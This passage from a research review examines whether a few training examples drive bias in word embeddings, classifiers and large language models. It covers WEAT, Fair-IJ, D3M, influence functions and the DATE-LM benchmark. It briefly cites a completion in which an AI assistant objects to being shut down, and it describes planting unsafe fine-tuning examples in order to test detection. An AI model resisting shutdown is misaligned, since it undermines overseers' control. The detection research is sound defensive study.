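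Part of the concentration therefore comes from the metric. Brunet and colleagues say so, and warn that someone could manipulate the score with a handful of well-chosen documents. It is unclear how much of the concentration this explains. The r² of 0.828 describes how far words move, not what share of the bias change comes from the rare words. A direct test would be to drop "hers" and "astronomy" from the lists and recalculate every score, but Brunet and colleagues don't report one. The word2vec result doesn't settle the question either, because it uses the same lists.

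### Later criticism of the test

Word frequency can distort WEAT scores even when no one removes any documents. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that when the test uses one male and one female word, a word with no gender association in the text gets a neutral score only if the male and female words are equally common. They add that this distortion rarely appears in practice because most gendered words have a counterpart of similar frequency. "Hers" is an exception, since "his" is about 1,700 times as common in Valentini and colleagues' counts.

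Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which destroys every real association but leaves word frequencies unchanged. Frequent words still appeared male-biased in both GloVe and word2vec. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) similarly finds that changing only how often words occur can substantially change estimates of gender and ethnic bias.

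*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) examines another weakness of WEAT. In many embeddings the vectors crowd into a few directions, which distorts cosine similarity. Ono and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that they varied equally in all directions, then repeated ten standard tests on seven models. Over 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance. On a science–arts test, GloVe's effect size fell only from 1.09 to 0.94, but word2vec's fell from 1.14 to 0.59 and was no longer significant. This casts more doubt on the word2vec result than on the GloVe result, although the embeddings they used were trained on other texts.

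The test is also of little use for predicting how an application that uses the embedding will behave. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They raised and lowered the bias of the embeddings and found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and gaps in the models' performance. Removing 0.07% of the articles can reverse a WEAT score, but that is weak evidence that the removal would change how an application treats people.

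None of these criticisms contradicts the finding that a few documents can reverse the score. The closest later work on that finding is *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021), which applied the same influence formula to a Simple English Wikipedia corpus of the same size. Instead of deleting the most influential documents, McGovern adjusted the weight of each document according to its score. The science–arts effect size fell 20%, from 0.577 to 0.461. But she calculated the new vectors with the formula and did not retrain, so this does not independently check the predictions. Her starting values also differ from those of Brunet and colleagues. She measured 0.577 on the science–arts test, where they measured 0.957, and 1.04 on the instruments–weapons test, where they measured 0.108. The score can evidently vary a great deal between setups that look almost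 the same.

### What came after static embeddings

GloVe and word2vec are static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Most language technology has since moved to models that generate text and to contextual models such as BERT, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Static embeddings are still common in social science, where Vallebueno and colleagues list uses ranging from historical archives to legal documents.

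Researchers still use WEAT, now on newer models than it was designed for. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to job postings with two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. For models that generate text, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) propose a replacement in *RPAM*. It keeps WEAT's structure but measures association by the probability that the model continues a prompt about one word with another, instead of by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, it detected all ten of the human associations in the original WEAT study.

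The method for tracing bias to documents is harder to apply to contextual models. Brunet and colleagues could update each word's vector separately because, with the neighbour vectors fixed, it depended only on that word's counts. In a contextual model all words share the same parameters, so removing a document can change the representation of words that it doesn't contain. *Rewriting History* (2025) retrained language models on edited documents instead of approximating the effect of the edits. In documents that mention a profession for which the model showed gender bias, it replaced the stereotypical pronouns with the opposite ones.

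## How concentrated is influence on bias in classifiers?

Two studies report that a limited part of a classifier's training data accounts for much of its bias. Sattigeri and colleagues nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap on three datasets by editing models to discount 500 training examples. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues raised a face classifier's worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6% by removing at least a fifth of its training images. Neither study reports a tail exponent or the top examples' share of total positive influence, so we have to infer from the results how concentrated the influence was.

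### Discounting 500 examples without retraining

Sattigeri and colleagues designed their method, Fair-IJ, for models that would take too much computation to retrain. "IJ" stands for "infinitesimal jackknife", the statistical name for the linear approximation behind influence functions.

Fair-IJ starts with a trained model and scores every training example by its influence on the gap in a validation set. The scores depend on the product H⁻¹∇M, which the researchers estimate by building an approximate Hessian out of the examples' gradients, so they never calculate second derivatives. They then sort the scores, take the k examples with the most positive influence, and shift the parameters in the direction that the formula predicts for removing those examples:

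θ_fair = θ̂ + Σₘ H⁻¹gₘ

The sum runs over the k chosen examples. The procedure repeats with a larger k until the validation gap stops falling.

Sattigeri and colleagues proved that removing every example with positive influence minimises the predicted gap. In practice, removing only the top k worked better, which they attribute to the straight-line approximation getting worse as more examples are removed. A simpler reason is also that the predicted gap can fall below zero, while the real gap can't because it is an absolute value. In the earlier two-group example, removing every record with positive influence would leave only positives in the minority and only negatives in the majority, turning the gap of 0.10 into a gap of 1 in the other direction.

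The researchers tested Fair-IJ on three datasets. In Adult, the model predicts whether a person's income is above a threshold, and the groups are men and women. In Coverage, it predicts whether a person has public health insurance, and the groups are black and white Californians in 2014. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups are comments that annotators marked as mentioning Muslims, and all other comments. After the edit, the demographic parity gap on test data fell from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.01 on Coverage, and from 0.17 to 0.03 on CivilComments.

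Sattigeri and colleagues also plotted the positive influence scores in sorted order, with a line marking off the top 500. The plot is weak evidence of a long tail, because any sorted list of scores rises towards the right, and they did not fit a distribution to the scores. If the scores for Adult were normally distributed, the largest would still be about six times the median positive score, and the top 500 would hold about 14% of the positive influence. Because the plot leaves out the negative scores, it doesn't show whether the examples that narrow the gap are as concentrated as the examples that widen it.

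### Is the edit the same as deleting 500 examples?

The size of the edit depends on a scaling factor as well as on k, the number of examples, because the approximate Hessian differs from the true one by an unknown factor. The researchers tried seven scaling factors between 0.01 and 10 and 40 values of k between 0 and 2,000, then kept the settings that gave the smallest gap on the validation set. The plot uses 500 examples for all three datasets, so they may have fixed k at that number, but the scaling factor still determines how far the parameters move.

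Tuning like this weakens the claim that 500 examples were responsible for the gap. With a factor of 10, the edit moves the parameters ten times as far as with a factor of 1, while the number of "removed" examples stays at 500. Tuning is still reasonable if the goal is a fairer model, and the researchers measured the final gaps on separate test data.

The formula for the edit also omits the factor 1/N, as their influence scores do. If the code follows the printed formula and the Hessian is accurate, the edit on Adult therefore moves the parameters 21,815 times as far as a deletion would. The smallest scaling factor would reduce that only to about 220 times. Error in the approximate Hessian could offset much of this, so the true ratio is unknown.

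Sattigeri and colleagues checked the approximation on small networks trained on 8,000 artificial points, and its scores closely matched those from an exact Hessian. However, they first rescaled the approximate scores to have the same mean as the exact ones, so the check supports the ranking of the examples but not the size of the predicted changes. They do not report retraining without the 500 examples and measuring the gap.

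### Would normally distributed scores be enough?

If the edit was equivalent to deleting 500 examples, we can check whether the results require a long tail by using the rule that the predicted change is noise times shape.

On Adult, 500 examples are 2.3% of the training set. If the scores are normally distributed, the top 2.3% lie more than about 2.0 standard deviations above zero, and the shape is the height of the normal curve at that point, 0.054. A fall of 0.17 then requires a noise of 0.17/0.054, or about 3.1. Dividing this by √21,815 gives a standard error of about 0.021 for the gap. The same calculation for the other datasets gives the fifth column below. The last column uses the upper limit on the shape instead, which gives the smallest standard error that could produce the fall under any distribution of scores.

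| Dataset | Training examples | Share made up by 500 | Fall in the gap | Standard error needed if scores are normal | Smallest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21,815 | 2.3% | 0.17 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Coverage | 44,168 | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 0.19% | 0.14 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

Researchers could estimate the actual standard error by retraining on many random resamples of the training data. If the standard error for Adult were 0.021 or more, normally distributed scores could explain the whole fall. Between 0.008 and 0.021, influence would have to be more concentrated than in a normal distribution. Below 0.008, deleting 500 examples could not produce the fall under the straight-line approximation, however uneven the scores were, so either the edit did more than delete examples or the approximation failed.

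Sattigeri and colleagues don't report this standard error, but a simple comparison gives a sense of scale. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, and roughly 30% of the men and 11% of the women have the higher income. The difference between these rates has a standard error of about 0.005 in a sample of 21,815. A model with only one predicted rate per group would therefore fall into the last category. Deleting 500 high-income men from its training data would narrow the gap by about 0.025, and narrowing it by 0.17 would take about 2,800 deletions.

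For CivilComments, a plain comparison of two groups' rates would have a standard error of 0.046 only if the smaller group had about 120 comments or fewer, which is one comment in 2,200. The real share is probably much higher, because researchers use this dataset to study bias against Muslims.

These experiments used neural networks, which can be much more sensitive to their training data than a comparison of two rates. For Adult and Coverage, the network had one hidden layer of 100 units. A gap in yes-or-no decisions can also change faster than a gap in average probabilities if many people are close to the cut-off. The results are therefore compatible with a long tail, but also with an edit much larger than deleting 500 examples. Retraining without the 500 examples would distinguish between these explanations.

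### What the edit cost in accuracy

For CivilComments, Sattigeri and colleagues also applied Fair-IJ to two pre-trained language models, BERT and T5, and trained only a small part of each. For BERT, they trained either a classifier on top of the model or a few "trigger tokens", which are artificial words added to every comment and adjusted during training. For T5, they trained only trigger tokens.

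They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Model and trained part | Balanced accuracy before and after | Demographic parity gap before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear classifier | 58.4% → 57.1% | 0.246 → 0.011 |
| BERT, small neural network | 59.3% → 58.6% | 0.261 → 0.008 |
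| BERT, 4 trigger tokens | 57.5% → 55.2% | 0.268 → 0.042 |
| BERT, 8 trigger tokens | 58.2% → 56.4% | 0.254 → 0.071 |
| BERT, 10 trigger tokens | 58.3% → 56.6% | 0.234 → 0.089 |
| T5, 4 trigger tokens | 59.9% → 55.2% | 0.170 → 0.008 |
| T5, 8 trigger tokens | 59.1% → 56.4% | 0.157 → 0.002 |
| T5, 10 trigger tokens | 59.3% → 54.9% | 0.158 → 0.004 |

The models lost 0.7 to 4.7 points, which can be a large share of their advantage because none was much better than guessing to begin with. T5 with four trigger tokens fell from 9.9 points above guessing to 5.2, losing nearly half of its advantage.

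Balanced accuracy dropped more when the researchers targeted the equalised odds gap. For T5 with eight trigger tokens, it fell from 59.1% to 52.6%, while the gap fell from 0.141 to 0.019. A classifier that guesses at random treats both groups the same, so part of this improvement may come from the model losing its ability to recognise toxic comments. This explanation doesn't fit the two BERT classifiers, whose equalised odds gaps fell from over 0.31 to about 0.13 while their balanced accuracy rose slightly.

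The results with BERT's trigger tokens were also unstable. Across five training runs, the standard deviation of the final demographic parity gap was between 0.056 and 0.069, about as large as the average gap.

### Retraining without each example in turn

The more recent *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the retraining that the Fair-IJ study lacks. The researchers trained a linear model on Adult, then retrained it without each example in turn and measured the actual change in the demographic parity gap. The influence function's estimates had a correlation close to 1 with the actual changes. The correlation was also close to 1 for a neural network, but the researchers retrained only its last layer, which behaves like a linear model.

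About half of the examples widened the gap, which rules out the extreme case in which only a few do. The same is true of any symmetric distribution, so we can't tell from this how heavy the tail is. These measurements would be enough to calculate the exact share of positive influence held by the top 1%, but the paper presents them as a scatter plot.

Qiao and colleagues conclude from the spread of the scores that most of the examples a typical removal method deletes are not main contributors to the bias, and that many harmful examples stay in the dataset. They therefore prefer to adjust the weights of all examples. Yang and colleagues also reduce weights across the dataset instead of deleting a small, fixed number of examples.

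The examples that most affected the gap were mostly different from those that most affected accuracy. Across all examples, the rank correlation between an example's effect on the gap and its effect on test loss was only −0.11.

### Which images hold back the worst group?

Jain and colleagues studied worst-group accuracy. Their method, D3M, uses datamodels to predict how each training image affects a classifier's accuracy on the groups where it does badly. It removes the images predicted to lower that accuracy and trains a new classifier on the rest. It needs group labels for the validation images but not for the much larger training set.

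The original datamodels required 300,000 trained networks. D3M uses a cheaper method called TRAK, which treats a trained network as if it were a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. For a validation image z, let g(z) be the gradient of the network's margin, which is the logarithm of the odds it gives to the correct answer. TRAK first multiplies this gradient by a random matrix, because a gradient with millions of entries is too long to work with, and the shorter version approximately preserves the dot products. The effect of training image i on the margin for z is then

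τ(z)ᵢ = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ g(zⱼ) g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of training image i. The structure is the same as in an influence function. The sum over all training images replaces the Hessian, and the factor 1 − pᵢ means that badly predicted images have more effect. TRAK averages the results over many networks to reduce the randomness of training. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, the preprint of the same study, specifies 100 networks, each trained on half of the data.

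The next step combines the effects on different groups. Let τ(g)ᵢ be the average effect of training image i on the validation images in group g, and let ℓ_g be the network's loss on that group. The group alignment score is

Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. A negative score means the image harms the groups the model does badly on, so the sign is the opposite of the one for influence on a gap.

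Suppose one group has a loss of 1.0 and three others each have a loss of 0.2. The weights are then about 0.43 for the first group and 0.19 for each of the others. A training image that lowers the first group's margin by 0.010 and raises each of the others by 0.005 has a score of −0.0014, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, its score would be +0.00125, and D3M would keep it.

### A fifth of the faces

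The main test was CelebA-Age, a set of celebrity photographs that the classifier has to sort into "young" and "old". Of the 50,000 training images, 40,000 show old men or young women and 10,000 show old women or young men. A classifier can therefore do well on most images by using gender as a clue to age, but it then misclassifies many old women and young men.

Balancing the groups by deletion means removing 30,000 images. Jain and colleagues report that D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. Elsewhere, they say it removed 2.4 times fewer images than balancing, which would be 12,500. The figures probably differ because D3M by default removes every image with a negative score, which they say slightly overestimates the best number to remove. The 75.6% worst-group accuracy comes from this default.

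If D3M follows its default rule, it removes every image whose negative score marks it as harmful, not just the most harmful few. The result therefore indicates that roughly a quarter of the images worsen the classifier's performance on the groups where it does badly, but it doesn't show whether the harm is spread evenly among those images or comes mostly from a few hundred of them.

Jain and colleagues compared D3M with two methods that use the group label of every training image. One deletes images until all groups are the same size. The other keeps every image but samples the groups equally often during training. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of each method on four datasets.

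| Dataset | No intervention | D3M | Equal groups by deletion | Equal groups by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 85.5% | 81.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 68.4% |

In CelebA-Blond, the classifier has to recognise blond hair, and 94% of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, it has to tell waterbirds, which usually appear against water, from landbirds, which usually appear against land. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" are more common in the contradictions.

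On CelebA-Age, equal sampling did exactly as well as D3M without removing any images. The improvement there may therefore come mostly from reducing the overall weight of old men and young women, and it is unclear how much choosing particular images adds. MultiNLI is better evidence that individual examples matter, because D3M raised worst-group accuracy by almost nine points, while making the groups equal raised it by about one point at most. Jain and colleagues give the number of removed examples only for CelebA-Age, so we can't tell how few were enough on MultiNLI.

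On Waterbirds, the smallest group has only 56 training images. Cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224 images, and a classifier trained on them still reached 85.5%. Almost any removal that reduces the imbalance seems to help on this dataset. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found the relevant images without influence scores by applying a fixed disturbance to each training image and checking whether the trained model's prediction flipped. Flips were much more common among images that did not follow the general pattern. Rebalancing training with these images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% without any group labels.

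Auto-D3M, a version of D3M that needs no group labels, did about equally well, with 81.0%. It groups validation images whose predictions depend on different training images from the rest. Jain and colleagues also applied Auto-D3M to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the class "red wolf", it raised accuracy on the harder group from 22.6% to 39.3%, and D3M with hand-assigned groups raised it to 52.4%. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. But each class has only 50 test images, so a few images can change the accuracy for a class a lot.

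### What the harmful images have in common

CelebA also records details such as hair colour and facial hair. Jain and colleagues used these details to find the subpopulations with the most negative average scores in CelebA-Age. These included young people with grey hair, and old people with bushy eyebrows or a "5 o'clock shadow". Many of the examples they randomly sampled from the worst of these subpopulations had labelling errors.

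Labeling errors would be a natural explanation for a few examples having so much influence, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report how many labels were wrong. The only error it describes is platinum blond hair recorded as grey, and the classifier isn't trained on the hair label. Only a wrong age label could directly distort its training.

The researchers then retrained the classifier without five whole subpopulations: young people with grey or blond hair, and old people with a 5 o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%, a gain of 11.7 points over the original classifier and about three fifths of the gain from D3M.

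So a large part of the effect comes from recognisable kinds of images rather than scattered individual cases. But people with sideburns or a 5 o'clock shadow are mostly men, so removing the old ones also reduces the excess of old men. The resulting 68.4% is almost the same as the 68.5% from deleting images to make the groups equal. The paper doesn't compare this result with removing the same number of random old men and young women, which would be needed to separate the effect of these kinds of images from the effect of balancing the groups.

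### How few is "few"?

Including the study of word embeddings, the share of the training data behind a "small number of examples" varies by a factor of almost 300:

| Training data | Removed or discounted | Share | Result | Retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 1,000 of 1.4 million | 0.07% | Gender association reversed | Yes |
| CivilComments | 500 of 269,038 | 0.19% | Gap fell from 0.17 to 0.03 | No |
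| Coverage | 500 of 44,168 | 1.1% | Gap fell from 0.22 to 0.01 | No |
| Adult | 500 of 21,815 | 2.3% | Gap fell from 0.18 to 0.01 | No |
| CelebA-Age | About 10,000 of 50,000 | 20% | Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 75.6% | Yes |

These percentages measure different things. The three Fair-IJ rows differ only because 500 examples are a larger share of a smaller dataset, so they don't show that influence is twelve times as concentrated in CivilComments as in Adult. The outcomes also differ, because reversing an association score is a different task from closing a gap in decisions. The CelebA-Age classifier still misclassified about a quarter of its worst group after the removal.

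The number of examples needed to close a gap also depends on whether one deletes or relabels them. In the two-group example, closing the gap required deleting 334 minority negatives, but relabeling 100 of them as positive would also close it. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) searches for small sets of such label changes, but uses them to reveal unfair treatment of specific test cases, not gaps between groups.

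These studies also don't find the smallest set that would work. Fair-IJ and D3M choose examples by their individual scores, ignoring how examples combine. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for each pair of examples in a set and attributes the effects of sets substantially better than earlier influence-based methods. A method like this might find smaller sets with the same effect.

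A more useful measure would compare the number of examples removed with the number that would have to be removed if all members of a group were interchangeable. On CelebA-Age, random balancing required removing 30,000 images and D3M about 10,000, so choosing particular images made removal about three times as efficient. On Adult, narrowing the gap by 0.17 would take about 2,800 deletions in the model with one rate per group, compared with 500 for Fair-IJ. Choosing particular examples would then be five or six times as efficient, but only if Fair-IJ's edit was equivalent to deleting 500 examples.

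## Does the same concentration appear in large language models?

When a large language model writes a particular piece of text, the influence of its training data on that text is more concentrated than a normal distribution would produce. It is unknown whether the same holds for differences between groups, because researchers have mostly measured other behaviours. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The main stage of its training, called pretraining, can use hundreds of millions of examples, which are unlabelled passages of text.

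### Scoring millions of passages

The most detailed measurement comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, in which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They chose a prompt and a completion, and estimated how much the completion's log-probability would rise if the training data contained one more copy of a given passage. The formula is the same as for a group gap, with the log-probability in place of M.

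The Hessian of such a model would have billions of rows, so the researchers approximated it one layer at a time with a method called EK-FAC. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds the block from two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale in each direction.

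They still needed the gradient of every passage they wanted to score. To save computation, they calculated each gradient once and compared it with dozens of completions. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

### A long tail without a dominant handful

In a scan of over 5 million passages with the 52-billion-parameter model, the 500 highest scores followed a power law for most completions. These 500 are the top 0.01%, so the fit describes only the far end of the distribution.

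Grosse and colleagues give exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for the three heaviest tails, one of which belongs to a completion in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. They say the standard deviation is infinite in all three cases, which can only be true if the exponents describe the density of the scores, although their printed formula for the cumulative distribution treats them as tail exponents. Density exponents are one higher than the tail exponents used in earlier sections, so the equivalent tail exponents are about 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6.

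They also measured the share of positive influence directly, using a model with 22 billion parameters. The top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the completion. If about half of all scores are positive, that share would be 7% under a normal distribution and 10% under a Laplace distribution, so even the least concentrated completion had a longer tail than either. The researchers suspect that the measured shares are too low, because noise in the many small scores inflates the total positive influence.

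But 1% of 5 million passages is 50,000 passages, and no single one had much effect. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted completions had a passage with a score above 1. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the completion's log-probability by 0.1, making the completion about 10% more likely. For comparison, a 50-token completion has a log-probability of about −35 if each token typically has a probability of one half. Although the scores were long-tailed, Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these completions from many passages together, not from one or a handful.

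### From one completion to a gap between groups

A group disparity in a language model is usually measured as an average over many prompts. For example, a researcher might compare how readily the model connects "he" and "she" with engineering across hundreds of sentences. Since influence estimates are linear, a training passage's influence on the average is the average of its influences on the individual prompts.

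Averaging over prompts makes influence less concentrated if each prompt depends on different passages. A passage with an influence of 0.1 on one prompt out of 1,000, and none on the others, has an average influence of 0.0001. A passage with an influence of 0.001 on every prompt has an average ten times as high. The passages that most influence the gap may therefore not stand out for any single prompt.

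If the scores for different prompts are independent, how much the tail flattens depends on its exponent. If the exponent is above 2, the average score approaches a normal distribution as the number of prompts grows, and the share held by the top 1% falls towards 7%. If the exponent is between 1 and 2, the average keeps the same exponent, because one huge score can still outweigh all the others. In the fits above, three completions have exponents between 1 and 2, and the rest have higher ones.

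The tail also remains if the same passages matter for many prompts, as happens for some tasks. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how models work through mathematical problems. In three of four cases, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another problem of the same type. However, individual documents had much less influence on this reasoning than on answers to factual questions. A stereotype that appears across many prompts could similarly depend on the same documents each time, with each document having only a small influence.

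A gap is also a difference, so a passage that makes "engineer" equally more likely after "he" and after "she" has no influence on it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of subtraction to trace grammar, scoring each training sentence by its influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. The same method would work for two sentences that differ only in a pronoun, but the distribution of these differences may have a different tail from the distribution of influence on either sentence alone.

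### Why later scores say little about the tail

Researchers can now score far more text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced the TrackStar method and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar compared each question with all 365 million passages in the pretraining data, without first filtering them by keyword.

TrackStar and several later methods, however, normalise the scores. They adjust each gradient for curvature, divide it by its length and compare only the directions. The result is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 and so cannot follow a power law. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge, explains that normalisation keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating. This helps in finding relevant text, but it removes one possible cause of a long tail. Normalised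 scores can rank passages by relevance but cannot measure their share of the total effect.

Even the ranking of examples by influence score needs careful interpretation. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical feature or fact, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the feature or fact. Similarly, documents that influence a gender gap might not mention gender.

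Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing any particular behaviour in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They measured how far each example moves the model towards the parameters it has at the end of training. If θ is the current list of parameters, θ* the final one and Δ the change from one training step, the contribution of that step is

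‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − (θ + Δ)‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

They then split this among the examples in the step. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, about 0–1% of examples had negative contributions for most of the first 70,000 training steps. The share rose to 8–10% near the end of training, at 143,000 steps. These scores therefore differ greatly from influences on a group gap, which add up to zero once training reaches a minimum.

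The study also gives a rough indication of how evenly examples contribute. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth of texts to predict accounted for about 25% of the rescaled contribution, and the easiest fifth for about 15%. This difference is mild, but the researchers sorted the texts by difficulty, not contribution, so a few texts within each fifth could still have very large contributions. They also sampled only 1,000 examples from each stretch of training. A sample of that size has about a 10% chance of including any example from the top 0.01%, the range in which Grosse and colleagues found power laws.

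### Finding planted examples

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a task called "toxicity/bias filtering", which tests whether attribution methods can find harmful training data. "Bias" here covers prejudiced and otherwise unsafe answers, not a measured gap between groups. The researchers mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned (further trained) pretrained models on the mixture. They ranked the training examples by their average influence on 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. They repeated this with three collections of unsafe examples.

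A harder version of the task also included 66 to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request. These examples are safe but resemble the unsafe ones in style.

The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The area is 1 if all the unsafe examples rank above all the others, and about 0.01 if the ranking is random.

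| Method | How it ranks examples | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | Safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Rep-Sim | Similarity of the model's internal activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | Similarity of compressed gradients | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Grad Sim | Similarity of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function | 0.609 | 0.334 |
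| Grad Dot | Product of gradients, without normalisation | 0.550 | 0.302 |

The classifiers, which use only the text of each example and not the trained model, did best and were barely affected by the refusals. The attribution methods often misclassified refusals as unsafe. Normalised scores also did better than unnormalised ones, so the methods that are best at finding harmful examples give the least information about the tail.

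For each of four methods, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe, retrained the model on the version without refusals, and counted how often the new model gave answers with the worst harm rating. Removing the examples chosen by LESS gave the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and collection, even though Wildguard was better at identifying unsafe examples. For Llama-3.2-1B on one collection, the rate was 52% after training on harmless data alone, 68% with the unsafe examples included, and 54% after removing the examples LESS chose.

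Removing 30 examples, fewer than half the number planted, undid most of the damage. But the results varied a lot. For one larger model, removing the 30 examples chosen by Rep-Sim raised the rate from 60% to 74%. The researchers also created the concentration themselves by putting all the unsafe material into less than 1% of the data, so the benchmark tests whether methods can find a few harmful examples, not whether a model's ordinary biases come from a few examples.

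Ordinary biases would also be harder to trace. With Pythia-1B, a model of similar size, the researchers started from the model's own unsafe answers instead of known unsafe examples. The attribution methods then did no better than chance on two of the three collections. Someone investigating a biased model often has only the model's own answers to start from.

### Tracing biases that nobody planted

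There is little direct evidence on group disparities. No one seems to have yet scored individual pretraining documents by their influence on such a disparity and reported how much of it the top documents account for.

The closest study is *Rewriting History*, which swapped stereotypical pronouns in documents mentioning certain professions. It tests for gender bias with 783 pairs of sentences, each with two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to. The measure of bias is the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. Retraining on the edited documents narrowed this gap in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for both male and female stereotypes. The edits covered only 500 steps of training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

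This is good evidence that these documents contribute to the gap, but it doesn't show how evenly, because the experiment changed all of them together. The same study's experiments with facts suggest that the contributions can be widely spread. To try to stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France". Across many such facts, they replaced 0.5–4.7% of the documents in a stretch of training. Accuracy fell but remained at least 30 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17–44% of the documents.

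*Small edits, large models* (2026) measured how much each training document influenced a model's values, averaged over 80 questions about animal welfare. About half of the 236 documents were Wikipedia articles edited by animal advocates. The model was trained five times, with the documents in a different order each time, and the ten most influential documents were edited articles in every run. In any one run, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. A clear pattern can therefore remain after averaging over many questions, but this one concerns a type of document that made up about half the data, not a few exceptional documents.

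A larger search found few biases with a single identifiable source. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a different bias, the tendency to keep giving the same answer when many answers are acceptable. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to make each of 4,442 "random" choices, such as naming a butterfly, 30 times. For 1,590 of these choices, it gave the same answer at least 20 times. They then searched the model's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples for ones that could explain the repeated answers. They found convincing matches for only a small fraction of the biases, including a request for a random number with the reply 42.

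Vo and colleagues think the other biases probably come from patterns spread across many examples, which is plausible, but their search is weak evidence for it. The search accepted only examples that contained the word "random", all the key words of the question and a short reply with the same answer, so it would have missed any less obvious source. It also covered only the fine-tuning data, while many of the most persistent biases were already present after pretraining. The researchers did not retrain the model without the matching examples, so even the convincing matches may not have caused the biases.

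## Why do some examples carry so much more influence than others?

An example has a large influence on a group disparity when the model predicts it badly and learning from it affects one group more than the other. In logistic regression, the estimated influence is the product of these two factors. Most examples have a low value for at least one factor, so their estimated influence is close to zero. The few examples with high values for both can have hundreds of times as much influence.

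### Residual times alignment

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of an example's inputs xₙ into a probability pₙ that the label yₙ is 1. With the usual logarithmic loss, the example's gradient is gₙ = (pₙ − yₙ)xₙ. Substituting this into the influence formula gives

Iₙ = (1/N) (yₙ − pₙ) aₙ, with aₙ = ∇Mᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ

The residual yₙ − pₙ is the label minus the prediction, and it lies between −1 and 1. The other factor, aₙ, is the example's alignment with H⁻¹∇M, the change in the parameters that raises the disparity most for a given small rise in the training loss. The alignment is high if this change would raise the example's weighted sum a lot.

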